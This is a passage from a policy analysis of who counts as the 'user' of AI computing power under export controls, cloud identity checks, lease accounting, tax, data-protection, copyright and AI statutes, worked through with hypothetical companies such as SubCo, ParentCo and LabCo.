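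That finding is weaker evidence about AI training. A hacker can abandon a cheap server after a few hours, but a developer training a large model needs thousands of connected chips for weeks and cannot easily start again elsewhere. The developer could still pass the initial check with false papers. Egan and Heim expect some customers to hide their owners, but think officials could investigate large customers individually because there would be few of them. This answer was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Egan and Heim expected more developers to cross the threshold as training runs grew, so officials would have to raise it or hire more investigators.

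The experience of banks supports both sides. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also began splitting transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try splitting training runs in the same way, and suggest that providers share information to catch them. Voci replies that cloud companies, unlike banks, have no international standards for identity checks, so strict American rules could send customers to foreign providers with weaker checks. Egan and Heim see the same danger and propose an international body to align the rules.

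On the training reports, the coalition said that providers cannot monitor what customers run and would have to rely on customers to report themselves. Voci proposed a trigger based on facts that providers can normally see: a set amount of computation, such as 10^26 FLOP, on export-controlled chips within a limited period, such as three months. The time limit would keep ordinary customers from crossing the threshold through years of other work, but it would also miss some large training runs, such as one that reached 10^26 FLOP after four months at a steady pace.

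Voci also warned that the Stored Communications Act generally forbids cloud providers from disclosing customer records without legal process or the customer's consent. Providers could ask for consent in their contracts, though some foreign customers would probably choose other providers.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared that resellers would have to share their customer lists, which are commercially valuable, with their suppliers. The draft mostly avoids this by having the reseller collect and keep the identity records. But for a large training run, ResellCo would have to give HostCo the customer's name, and could then lose one of its biggest accounts to HostCo.

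### Verifying ownership after the US exemption

Ownership is harder to verify than a name or an address. The coalition says that providers rarely ask who owns a business customer and that this information is often not public. In 2023 Egan and Heim expected a new federal reporting requirement to help. From January 2024, many companies formed or registered in the United States had to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury agency, who owned or controlled them. FinCEN used the same tests of substantial control and 25 percent ownership that later appeared in the KYC proposal.

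In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, and the exemption continues in 2026. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their owners, but they do not have to name American ones.

The change matters most when a customer claims to be American. ParentCo could form a Delaware company to rent chips. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would need to know whether all the company's beneficial owners were US persons, because a wholly American customer would not face the remaining checks. The company could supply genuine incorporation papers and a false list of owners, and it would no longer have to file a federal ownership report that might contradict the list.

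Cloud providers could not have searched the FinCEN records, since Congress limited access mainly to public authorities and to banks with their customers' consent. Investigators therefore lose more from the exemption than providers do. The exemption does not affect SubCo and LabCo, Japanese companies that would have to report only if they registered to do business in the United States. To check who owns them, a provider would have to rely on Japanese records and on what the companies told it.

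## Who controls the machines under lease and service tests

Company records can show who owns SubCo, but not which chips it has a right to use. Its contract may give it 600 particular chips for five years, or only a claim on whatever chips are free that day. Under one view of attribution, the user is the party that controls the hardware for the term of the contract, so a customer is the user if it leases machines but not if it buys a computing service.

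Accountants and tax officials have distinguished leases from services for decades, for reasons unrelated to AI. A company that leases a machine has taken on a debt and gained the use of an asset, and investors want to see both in its accounts. Under older US tax rules, an owner could lose a tax credit by leasing equipment to a government body or a tax-exempt organisation, but could keep the credit by using the same equipment to provide them with a service. *Rev. Rul. 2011-24* (2011), a ruling by the US tax authority, the IRS, cites a 1968 decision of this kind about telephone switchboards.

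### What counts as a lease under IFRS 16

IFRS 16 is the accounting standard for leases in much of the world outside the United States. The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 16 Leases* defines a lease as a contract that gives a customer control over the use of an identified asset for a period in exchange for payment. A company checks whether a contract meets this definition when the contract begins, and again only if its terms change.

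A lease first requires an identified asset. The contract can name the asset, for example by listing the serial numbers of the 75 eight-chip servers that hold SubCo's 600 chips. The supplier can also identify an asset by making a particular machine available to the customer.

Even a named asset does not count if the supplier has a substantive right to substitute another one. The right is substantive only if the supplier can in practice swap the asset throughout the period of use and expects to gain more from the swap than it costs. Suppose ResellCo could save $200,000 by moving SubCo's work to another part of the data centre. If suitable chips were available and the move cost $50,000 in staff time and lost computing, the right would be substantive. If the move cost $300,000, accountants would disregard the clause that allowed it.

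A supplier cannot avoid a lease by reserving a right to substitute machines that it is unlikely to use. The right is not substantive if the supplier can use it only after a certain date or event, or if using it would benefit the supplier only in circumstances that seem unlikely when the contract begins. *IFRS 16 Leases Illustrative Examples*, from the IASB, which writes the standard, describes a landlord that may move a shop to another unit at the landlord's expense. The landlord would benefit only in the unlikely event that a major new tenant arrived, so the shop has a lease. Replacing a broken machine does not count as substitution either. A customer that cannot readily tell whether the supplier's right is substantive must presume that it is not. This presumption could make many cloud customers lessees, because they rarely know their provider's costs.

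The result can also depend on whether the accountant assesses one chip or a whole cluster. A provider can easily replace one chip, but may have nowhere to move a customer that needs thousands of connected chips. A 2022 staff paper, the IFRS Foundation's *Definition of a lease*, analyses this question separately. Grant Thornton's *Insights into IFRS 16*, an accounting firm's guide, assesses each battery in a bus battery contract separately, because each powers one bus and the buses run independently. Chips in a large training job constantly exchange results, so there is a good case for assessing them together. The provider would then find it harder to show a real right to substitute, and the customer would more often be in control.

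### A share of a larger machine

Cloud customers often buy an amount of capacity rather than particular machines. Under IFRS 16, part of an asset can be an identified asset if it is physically distinct, such as one floor of a building. A part that is not physically distinct counts only if it makes up substantially all of the asset's capacity.

The IASB illustrates the difference with a cable of 15 optical fibres between Hong Kong and Tokyo. In one contract, the customer has a lease because it gets three particular fibres for 15 years, connects its own equipment to them and decides what data to send. In the other, the customer gets capacity equal to three fibres but has no lease, because the supplier runs the equipment and chooses which fibres carry the data.

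By the same reasoning, SubCo could lease 600 named chips at HostCo, but not 30 percent of the combined computing power of all 2,000. The standard gives no percentage for "substantially all", but 30 percent is far too low.

Some contracts are harder to classify as leases or services. According to Lockwood, a commentator on computing infrastructure, the neocloud CoreWeave guarantees customers exclusive access each month to a subset, perhaps 95 percent, of the chips they have reserved. If the reservation is for specific chips, the customer still has nearly all of their capacity, so the contract could still count as a lease.

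### Economic benefits and decisions about use

The customer must also have the right to substantially all the economic benefits from using the asset. It can obtain them by using the asset, holding it or subletting it. SubCo could therefore control its 600 chips even in a month when it ran nothing on them. ResellCo could pass the same test by subletting chips it had leased from HostCo, so two companies can each hold a lease of the same chip. A regulator that adopted this test would need another rule, presumably one that attributed the chip to the last company in the chain.

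A right to a share of the proceeds from an asset does not by itself give control of the asset. In 2021 the committee that interprets the standard considered an electricity retailer that had agreed to swap the market price of a wind farm's electricity for a fixed price, and that also received all the farm's renewable energy credits. The committee found no lease because the retailer had no right to the electricity itself. Similarly, an investor entitled to part of a model's revenue would not control the chips that trained it.

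Finally, the customer must have the right to decide how and for what purpose the asset operates. The relevant decisions affect the asset's economic benefits, such as what it produces, how much, when and where. Running and maintaining the asset usually do not count. The supplier can set limits to protect itself without removing the customer's control. For example, HostCo could ban cryptocurrency mining and require notice of large training runs, and SubCo could still control the chips.

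Accountants therefore reach a different result from maritime lawyers. Under IFRS 16, a customer that hires a named ship for five years and chooses its cargo and ports has a lease, even if the owner's crew sails it. Under maritime law, this would normally be a time charter, and the owner would remain responsible for the ship. The managed cluster, which resembled a time charter, would be leased to the customer under the accounting test if its machines were identified.

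In the first of two IFRS Foundation examples about servers, a telecommunications company installs servers at a customer's premises to provide network services of an agreed quality for two years. The supplier decides how the servers carry data and can reconfigure or replace them. The customer chose the level of service before the contract began and cannot change it without modifying the contract. The customer therefore has no lease, even though the servers are in its building.

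In the second case, the customer has a lease. It gets a particular server for three years, decides which data to store there and how the server fits into its business, and can change those decisions at any time. The supplier repairs the server and replaces it only if it malfunctions.

A customer does not gain control of an asset by ordering its output in advance. In another example, a company orders shirts from a factory with spare capacity. The company does not control the factory, even though the supplier has no other factory that could make the shirts. ParentCo is in much the same position when it orders a model from LabCo. If LabCo's 300 chips are identified, all of them are attributed to LabCo under the test. An exception covers a customer that designs an asset so that all the relevant decisions are fixed in advance, as with a solar farm. General-purpose chips leave those decisions open,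 so the exception would rarely apply to them.

The US standard, ASC 842, defines a lease in almost the same way, because the American and international boards developed their standards together. The standards differ mainly in how customers report leases. Under IFRS 16, customers record nearly every lease as an asset that loses value and a debt that bears interest. ASC 842 treats finance leases similarly, but customers usually spread the cost of other leases, called operating leases, evenly over the term. This changes the pattern of reported expenses but not who controls the machine.

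### The six factors in US tax law

US tax law decides whether a contract is a lease or a service contract by weighing several factors together, without requiring the contract to pass each one. *Internal Revenue Code § 7701*(e) treats a contract presented as a service contract as a lease if that is the proper treatment given all the relevant factors. It lists six factors without ranking them and allows others. The table applies them to a cluster that one customer rents for five years in the provider's building.

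| Factor pointing to a lease | Five-year dedicated cluster |
|---|---|
| The customer has physical possession | Points to a service: the provider holds the machines |
| The customer controls the property | Unclear: the customer chooses the work, but the provider maintains the machines |
| The customer has a significant economic or possessory interest in the property | Arguably a lease: five years may be most of the chips' useful life |
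| The provider does not risk a substantial loss of income or extra cost if it fails to perform | Points to a service if outages substantially reduce the customer's bill |
| The provider does not use the property at the same time to provide significant services to unrelated customers | Points to a lease |
| The total price does not substantially exceed the property's rental value | Depends on how much of the price covers power, cooling and staff |

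Two competent tax advisers could disagree about whether this cluster is leased or provided as a service. The 2011 IRS ruling shows that a customer's exclusive use of equipment does not by itself create a lease. A telecommunications company supplied a customer with a dedicated circuit, which the company operated and repaired as part of its larger network. The IRS classified the circuit as a service. It treated the router and other equipment on the customer's premises as leased, because the customer's staff operated and repaired that equipment and the customer had to pay if it was lost.

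The ruling also cites a case in which the court considered whether the customer paid for a period of time or for each procedure the machine performed. Cloud providers often charge by the chip-hour, which resembles a lease on this point even when the customer rents for only an afternoon.

### The US regulation on cloud transactions

In 2019, the US Treasury and the IRS proposed applying these factors to cloud contracts. They abandoned that approach in the final regulation, section 1.861-19, published in the Federal Register (2025), which took effect on 14 January 2025. The regulation defines a cloud transaction as one that gives a person on-demand network access to computer hardware, digital content or similar resources, and it classifies every such transaction as a service.

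The regulation classifies its first two examples as services. The first is ordinary infrastructure rental. In the second, the provider places designated servers in the customer's building and promises not to use them for anyone else. If the provider supplied only the servers, without on-demand network access to computing capacity, the regulation would not cover the contract and the older factors would apply. Under IFRS 16, however, the customer in the second example would probably have a lease, since it has exclusive use of designated servers and chooses the software.

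The Treasury and the IRS had asked the public for realistic examples of cloud transactions that were really leases. Nobody described one, and the officials could not identify one either. They reasoned that providers typically keep possession and economic control of the servers, decide which ones to use and can replace them. They also expected a definite rule to be easier for companies to follow than a list of factors. Some commenters had also feared that the way officials interpreted the factors for cloud contracts would affect companies that lease buildings and other infrastructure to cloud providers.

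The argument from typical contracts is weaker for the second example, because a provider that dedicates particular servers to one customer gives up some of its freedom to use them. The stronger reason for a uniform rule there is that it avoids disputes over borderline cases.

The regulation also applies only to the international parts of the tax code, where the classification of a payment helps determine which country it comes from. Rent generally comes from the place where the customer uses the property, and service income from the place where the provider does the work. The IRS's *Source of Income From Cloud Transactions* (2025) proposed separate rules for locating cloud income. EY's *Treasury releases guidance package on classifying and sourcing digital content* (2025) reports that the Treasury also asked for comments on extending the classification rules beyond international tax.

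The uniform rule would work badly for attribution because export-control officials who adopted it would never attribute computing power to a cloud customer, even one that had sole use of a cluster for years.

### Three contracts for the same training job

Suppose SubCo needs 600 chips to train a model and can choose among three contracts with ResellCo. The code, data and finished model would be the same under all three.

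| Contract | IFRS 16 | Section 7701(e) factors | Section 1.861-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 named chips for five years | Probably a lease | Mixed | Service |
| Capacity equal to 600 chips for five years, which ResellCo may move | Service if the right to move it is substantive | Mostly point to a service | Service |
| On-demand chips by the hour | Usually a service | Mostly point to a service | Service |

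With the named chips, ResellCo can replace a server only for repairs or upgrades, and SubCo decides what the chips run. Under IFRS 16, SubCo would control all 600.

Under the second contract, ResellCo can move SubCo's work among the 1,200 chips it has reserved from HostCo. If ResellCo can do this cheaply and gains by fitting the work into gaps between other customers' jobs, SubCo controls no chips. But if SubCo's job ties up 600 connected chips for months at a time, ResellCo may have no practical way to move it. SubCo could then have a lease even though the contract lets ResellCo move its work.

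On-demand rental looks simpler, since ResellCo picks the chips each time and SubCo has no claim on them the next day. On a strict reading of IFRS 16, it could still be a lease, because SubCo has exclusive use of particular chips for the hour. The standard sets no minimum term, and one of its examples is a week-long truck lease. Accountants seldom need to settle this, because customers may report leases of 12 months or less as an ordinary expense. A regulator would have more reason to settle it, because SubCo could keep renewing its hourly rentals for a year.

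A contract can also give control for less time than its dates suggest. Under IFRS 16, a lease stops being enforceable once each side can end it with no more than an insignificant penalty. Penalties include economic losses as well as contractual payments. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX run into 2029, but from early 2027 either company can end them with 90 days' notice. By this test, Anthropic's enforceable control could last months rather than years, unless ending the agreements would be costly for one of the companies.

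### Large users of shared capacity

Attributing computing power to whoever controls the machines has practical advantages. Companies already judge who has control when they prepare their accounts, and auditors check that judgement. It depends mainly on contractual rights that both sides can read. This approach also covers chips that a customer keeps idle.

But the control test can miss a much larger user. Suppose a provider has 200,000 H100s and a customer buys a steady tenth of their combined capacity, equal to 20,000 chips. The test attributes no chips to this customer because the provider decides from hour to hour which ones do the work. Yet at 40 percent of maximum speed, the customer could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about two weeks. SubCo would need about 16 months on the 600 named chips that the test attributes to it.

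A customer that can get the same computing from any of 200,000 chips does not need to control a particular one, so a barred company would have good reason to ask for pooled capacity. A sham substitution clause would fail under IFRS 16, but a large provider with many identical chips could offer a genuine one at little cost.

The biggest developers tend to reserve particular clusters for their training runs, which is a fair defense of the test for much of today's training. The defense is weaker for work that divides easily among separate machines, such as answering users' questions or generating training data.

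Splitting contracts is easier to prevent. The IFRS Foundation requires companies to combine contracts negotiated as a package and signed at about the same time with the same supplier or its affiliates. SubCo could not escape the test by signing 75 one-server contracts with ResellCo, but it could still spread its work among unrelated providers.

The defender can also point out that every chip is attributed to someone, because the provider controls whatever its customers do not. This is enough for a rule about the security of the machines, but it leaves the same gap in a ban on Chinese companies' use of computing power as attributing chips to their owner does.

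The more promising reply is to drop the requirement of an identified asset and ask who has the right to direct a given amount of capacity. The larger customer would then be the user of 20,000 chips' worth of computing, wherever the provider ran it. This test would define control as control of the computation rather than of a machine, and regulators would have to rely on usage records as well as contracts to apply it.

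## Who decides what is computed

On one view of attribution, the user of computing power is the party that decides what to compute and for what purpose, wherever the machines are and whoever pays for them. A customer that buys a tenth of a large provider's pooled capacity is, on this view, the user of that share because it decides what the share computes, even though it controls no particular chip.

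The party that directs the computing can do what most AI rules require. A developer can change the training data, add safety tests or cancel a run, while HostCo can only disconnect the machines. The test also covers a developer's computing across different providers. Anthropic spreads its jobs across chips from several suppliers, and a rule based on direction would count that computing together without requiring regulators to examine each lease. A clause that let ResellCo move SubCo's work around the data centre would not change who counts as the user, because SubCo would still decide what the work was.

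A test based on who directs the computing misses reserved chips that sit idle. Nobody is directing them, but the company that reserved them could start using them within minutes. The test therefore suits rules about computing that has already happened better than rules about available capacity.

### Four signs of direction

To decide who directs a computation, a regulator could look at who chooses the model's design and data, who launches and stops the job, who holds the credentials to access the machines, and who keeps the finished weights.

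| Act | Where the evidence is | SubCo's 600 chips | LabCo's 300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the design and data | Code history, internal messages | SubCo, or ParentCo if its engineers decide | LabCo, within the terms of ParentCo's order |
| Launching and stopping the job | Scheduler logs | SubCo | LabCo |
| Holding the credentials | Account records | SubCo | LabCo |
| Keeping the weights | Storage and transfer records | SubCo, perhaps with a copy for ParentCo | ParentCo, after delivery |

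Credentials alone are weak evidence of who directs the computing, since a contractor may hold them on someone else's instructions. The power to stop a job is also ambiguous, because HostCo can cut the electricity, ResellCo can close the account and ParentCo can cancel its order. The power to stop a run, change the data or design, and start it again is a better sign. Who receives the weights shows who ends up with the capability, but only once the computing is over. The choice of design and data is probably the best evidence, and it is also the hardest for an outsider to see.

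SubCo directs its 600 chips if its own engineers select the data, approve each run and receive the weights. If ParentCo's engineers do these things, ParentCo directs the chips, even though every login is in SubCo's name. Owning shares in SubCo does not by itself mean that ParentCo directs the chips, because a parent company can leave a subsidiary to run its own research.

### Controllers and processors in European data protection

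European data-protection law has used a similar test since the 1990s. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller is the party that determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, and it bears most of the duties. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, describes purposes and means as the why and how of the processing in its *Guidelines 07/2020*.

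The controller must decide the purposes and means of processing, but it does not have to decide every technical detail. Mayer Brown (2020) explains that regulators reserve the "essential" means for the controller: which data to process, about whom, for how long, and who may have access. The processor may decide "non-essential" means, such as the type of hardware or software and the security measures.

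A cloud host is therefore usually a processor. In one of the Board's examples, an employer hires a hosting company to store encrypted data on the host's servers. The host supplies the machines but does not decide what the data is used for. It is still a processor even if it sells the same standard service worldwide, provided that the customer approves how the service handles the customer's data.

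A cloud provider is not necessarily a processor. According to the National Law Review, the role depends on what a company does in a specific context, not on its line of business. The contract is helpful evidence of the role but does not decide it. According to Bird & Bird's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on controllers and processors*, a company that uses the data for its own purposes is a controller even if its contract calls it a processor. A controller does not need access to the data, so a company like ParentCo could be one without ever logging in.

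The GDPR applies only to personal data, but its test adapts well to training. The essential means would be the model's design, the training data, the size of the run and who receives the weights. The type of chip, the scheduler and how the job is spread across servers would be non-essential. HostCo and ResellCo would resemble processors, and SubCo would resemble a controller.

LabCo is harder to classify. The Board discusses a comparable case in which a company hires an accounting firm to audit its books. The firm is a controller in its own right if it works without detailed instructions and decides which data it needs and how long to keep it. It may be a processor if the client gives very detailed instructions and no law fixes the firm's tasks. By the same reasoning, LabCo directs the training if ParentCo asks only for a working model, and ParentCo directs it if ParentCo specifies the design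 and data.

The line between essential and non-essential means drew criticism before the Board adopted the final guidelines in July 2021 (Digital Policy Alert, *Adoption of Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor*). The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2020) pointed out that retention periods and security measures are often off-the-shelf features, and argued that a provider does not become a controller by offering them. McAuley, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, wanted the Board to clarify how far technology providers influence purposes and means, especially where they have much more power than their customers. Both points apply to AI services, where a customer may approve a training method by selecting it from options the provider chose.

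### Cartoon Network and Aereo

Copyright law has dealt with a narrower version of the problem, which is whether the customer or the company performs the act when the customer operates the company's machine remotely. With a home video recorder, the viewer made the copy. The Congressional Research Service's *Cartoon Network LP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* describes how film studios sued Sony over its recorders in the 1970s, accusing it of contributing to infringement by its customers.

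The American cable company Cablevision later planned to keep recording equipment on its own premises. When a customer chose a programme at home, Cablevision's system would save a copy in hard-drive space assigned to that customer. Television and film companies sued, claiming that Cablevision itself made the copies. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (Walker, 2008). It held that the customer made the copy, because the system copied a programme automatically when the customer asked. The court compared Cablevision to a shop owner who charges customers to use a photocopier on the premises (quoted in Filewrapper, *Second Circuit*, 2008).

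The court distinguished between commanding a machine, which obeys automatically, and asking an employee, who then chooses to operate the copier. SubCo is commanding a machine when it uses ResellCo's chips, because a scheduler runs whatever SubCo submits. ParentCo's order to LabCo is a request to people, who then decide how to carry it out. LabCo is therefore the user of its 300 chips under the court's distinction, however detailed ParentCo's instructions are. ParentCo could be the user under the data-protection test, which allows a party to act through someone else.

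Six years later, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result for a service that also waited for customers' commands. Aereo let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet. According to Justia's *ABC v. Aereo, Inc* (2014), when a subscriber selected a show, Aereo's server tuned an antenna dedicated to that subscriber to the broadcast carrying it. The system converted the signal into data and streamed it to the subscriber. Aereo argued that it merely supplied equipment. Writing for a majority of six in *American Broadcasting Co, Inc. v. Aereo, Inc*, Justice Breyer (2014) concluded that Aereo itself performed the programmes publicly.

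Justice Scalia would have applied the photocopier reasoning. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology-policy site, quotes his view that "subscribers call all the shots", since Aereo's system relayed nothing until a subscriber selected a programme. According to a summary by the Federalist Society, a US legal organisation, he considered it decisive that Aereo played no role in selecting the content.

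*Cartoon Network* was mainly about who made a copy, while *Aereo* was about who performed a work publicly. Congress had rewritten the law on performance in 1976 to cover cable companies, after the Supreme Court twice held that they only helped viewers receive broadcasts. The majority in *Aereo* thought the company was so similar to those cable companies that its customer-operated antennas made no difference. Another difference is that Cablevision had permission to transmit the programmes, while Aereo had no licence from the broadcasters.

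*Aereo* is weak support for treating every machine operator as the user. The majority did not say that Aereo was the party whose deliberate act caused each transmission, and it left cloud computing and remote recorders for another case. It also accepted that a customer's part in operating the equipment and choosing the content could matter for other services. A provider like HostCo, which rents out general-purpose machines and supplies no content, is much more like the photocopier shop than like Aereo. But the decision shows that lawmakers can attribute an act to the company that runs a service even if customers start every transaction.

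### Developers under California and New York law

AI statutes mostly place duties on whoever made a model and do not mention the hardware. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it. The definition does not depend on who owns the chips or holds the cloud account. Frontier developers must publish basic information about a new model when they deploy it and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

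HostCo trains nothing, so it would not be a developer however large its data centre was. LabCo would be one if its training run were large enough. ParentCo's status depends on what "initiated" means. The bill pairs "trained, or initiated the training of" with "has used, or intends to use", which suggests a distinction between finished runs and runs still in progress. On that reading, the definition covers LabCo from the first day of training and does not cover ParentCo. In ordinary English, "initiated" could also cover a company that orders a model, but the first reading seems better.

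LabCo would then be responsible for a model that it no longer holds. Delivering the model to ParentCo for use would count as deployment, because the bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for purposes such as use or modification. LabCo would have to publish the required information when it delivered the model. If the model later caused a serious incident inside ParentCo, LabCo might never find out, and ParentCo would have no duty as a developer to report it.

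New York considered a remedy for this. The New York State Legislature's *A. 6453*, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as introduced, would have made anyone who received full intellectual property rights in a model its developer, if the seller kept none. The amended act, set out in the Legislature's *S. 8828*, adopts California's definition of a developer and has no such clause in its definitions. But it requires large developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their owners, and to renew it when a model's ownership changes. It also defines "person" to include a group acting in concert, so several laboratories that trained a model together could be a single developer.

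These definitions may change again. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definition of a frontier developer (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). A presidential order also directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) identifies both states' laws as likely targets.

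### The provider under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is the party that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat company A as the provider if company B develops a model on A's behalf and A places it on the market. A is also the provider if it uploads its own model to an online repository that company C hosts.

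ParentCo, rather than LabCo, would therefore be the provider if ParentCo sold LabCo's model in Europe under its own name, even though LabCo's engineers made the technical decisions and launched the job. The job could be large enough to produce a general-purpose model. At 40 percent of maximum speed, LabCo's 300 chips would need about ten days to pass 10^23 operations, which the Commission uses as a rough sign of such a model.

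The result changes if LabCo develops a model on its own initiative and licenses it to ParentCo. Suppose LabCo delivers the model in Asia, and ParentCo builds it into a product that it sells in Europe. The European Commission would then treat LabCo as the provider, unless LabCo had clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU, in which case ParentCo would be the provider. The chips and the training run could be the same whether LabCo was working on ParentCo's behalf or selling its own product, so officials would have to establish which it was doing.

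| Law | Arrangement | LabCo | ParentCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | LabCo trains a model to ParentCo's order | Developer | Developer only if ordering a model counts as initiating its training |
| EU AI Act | LabCo trains a model on ParentCo's behalf, and ParentCo sells it in Europe | Not the provider | Provider |
| EU AI Act | LabCo licenses its own model outside Europe, and ParentCo sells a product containing it in Europe | Provider, unless it excluded the EU | Provider only if LabCo excluded the EU |

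The table assumes that the model is large enough and has the necessary connection to each place.

It is less certain who counts as the provider when several organisations develop a model for a consortium that then places it on the market. The Commission decides case by case, and usually regards the coordinator as the provider, but sometimes the consortium itself. A coordinator may not have chosen any of the data or run any of the jobs, so this approach prioritises having one clear contact over identifying whoever directed most of the computing.

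The EU definition also depends on whether the model is placed on the EU market. If ParentCo kept the model for research in China, there might be no provider, however much computing the training took. That makes sense for a law meant to protect people in Europe from unsafe products. The definition would not work for export controls, because a model that its owner never sells can still serve a military purpose.

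The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission will still base its enforcement on them, and has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the act, applies from 27 July 2026. It is unclear whether the amendments affect who counts as a provider. Mayer Brown also dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, probably by mistake, since the Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025.

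### Running a finished model

Training is usually one large job that somebody plans. Running a finished model, known as inference, consists of many small jobs, and two parties contribute to each. Suppose LabCo completes ParentCo's order and then uses its 300 chips to offer its own model, and a law firm in Osaka pays for access.

LabCo selects the model's weights, writes the instructions that accompany every request, limits the length of answers and blocks some uses. Its software assigns each request to chips and processes it together with requests from other customers. The law firm writes the question and sends it with an access key. LabCo's chips start work for the firm only when this request arrives, and the firm keeps the answer.

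Under the photocopier reasoning, the law firm directs each run because LabCo's system responds automatically. But a model's answer depends heavily on LabCo's weights and instructions, whereas a photocopier reproduces the customer's page. Even Scalia's reasoning only partly helps LabCo, because he relied on the fact that Aereo had no role in selecting the content.

The data-protection test clearly settles who controls the clients' files, but not who controls the chips. The firm is the controller of the files because it decides why they go into the model. LabCo is a processor unless it also uses the files for its own purposes, such as training its next model. Being the controller of the files doesn't let the firm decide what else the chips compute.

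The law firm directs the task, but LabCo directs the computing capacity, because it decides what software the chips run and could replace the model tomorrow. The firm cannot use the chips to train a model or to run a different one. A rule against harmful requests should therefore start with the firm, and a rule about who has AI chips at their disposal should start with LabCo.

AI laws already divide the roles this way. The EU's AI Act uses a separate term, "deployer", for a party that uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of its work. SB 53 refers to a model evading the control of "its frontier developer or user", which distinguishes the user from the developer. A developer that runs a model for its own purposes fills both roles, and SB 53 requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from such internal use.

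Attributing all the capacity to LabCo becomes less convincing as a customer grows. Generating one token (a word or part of a word) takes roughly two operations for each of the model's weights. If a customer ran 10,000 copies of a model with 100 billion weights, each producing 50 tokens a second, the work would take 10^17 operations a second. 250 H100s could do this at 40 percent of their maximum speed, but text generation usually achieves a lower share, so it would take more chips in practice. Such a customer would have most of the benefit of a cluster nearly the size of LabCo's without choosing the software that ran on it.

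Some customers direct both the task and the capacity. For example, SubCo could download an openly available model and run it on its 600 rented chips. It would then choose the weights, instructions and questions, and nobody else would have a good claim to be the user.

Customised models are an intermediate case, because many model companies let customers adapt a model through an online interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. The Commission's guidelines leave open whether the customer or the original provider has then modified the model, but they list control over the weights as a potentially important factor. If the model company keeps the weights, decides where they run and can withdraw them, there is a strong case that it directs the computing capacity, even though the customer supplied the new data.

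AI agents make it harder to say that a customer triggers each run. An agent is a model that carries out a series of steps with software tools, and it may send hundreds of requests after a single instruction. It may also choose training data, submit a training job and stop the job if the results are poor. Even an agent that did all this would not be the user, because it is not a legal person and cannot owe duties.

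The court in *Cartoon Network* contrasted a machine that obeys with an employee who decides, and an AI agent resembles both. The more workable rule is to attribute the agent's computing to the party that gave it the task and the credentials, since that party can narrow the task or withdraw access. If SubCo tells an agent to improve a translation model and lets it use the 600 chips, SubCo directs the resulting training runs even if no employee approved them individually. The rule fits less well if the agent starts a run that SubCo never wanted, but SubCo's control over the credentials still justifies counting the computing as its own. The company that trained or configured the agent may share the blame for that run.

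### Contract developers and managed training

The main objection to the directing-party test is that several companies may each decide part of what is computed. Two versions of ParentCo's order show how much the test's result depends on the details.

In one version, ParentCo supplies the data, fixes the model's design, reviews the results every week and can tell LabCo to change or stop the run. LabCo's engineers type the commands, but ParentCo makes the decisions that matter, so it directs the training under the data-protection test. In the other version, ParentCo asks LabCo to deliver within six months a model that reaches a stated score on a legal translation test, and leaves the rest to LabCo. LabCo then directs the training, even though ParentCo could receive an equally capable model either way.

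In managed training, the customer supplies the data and the provider's software runs the job. If the customer can download the weights, there is a good reason to call it the directing party, because it has decided what the model should learn and can use the result as it likes. If the weights must stay with the provider, the customer has bought something closer to access to a finished model.

Lawmakers could reduce these disputes by presuming that whoever is to keep the weights directed the training, unless that party proves otherwise from its contracts and messages. This would put the burden of proof on a company with access to the evidence, much as maritime law makes a shipowner prove that it handed over the ship. ParentCo would then be the presumed user of LabCo's 300 chips from the start of the job.

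The presumption would help where ParentCo had given detailed instructions and wanted to hide them, but not where it had specified only the test score the model had to reach, since it could then show truthfully that LabCo had made every technical choice. The test also gives a barred company a reason to leave those choices to its contractor, which probably knows more about training models. A rule meant to keep a capability away from ParentCo would have to depend on what ParentCo receives as well as what it decides.

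## Who bears the risk and takes the gain

ParentCo may leave every technical decision to LabCo but still pay for the training and receive the finished model. On another view of attribution, that is enough to make ParentCo the user, because the user is the party with the predominant economic interest in the computing power. That party stands to lose the most if the computing is wasted and to gain the most if it succeeds.

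Who pays for the model and gains from it is harder to disguise than who makes the decisions, because ParentCo cannot give up the model without losing what it paid for. An investigator may also be able to trace payments through banks and auditors long after the engineers have deleted their messages. In tax and lending cases, courts have looked past the terms of contracts to the parties' economic interests, with mixed results.

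### Economic substance in tax law

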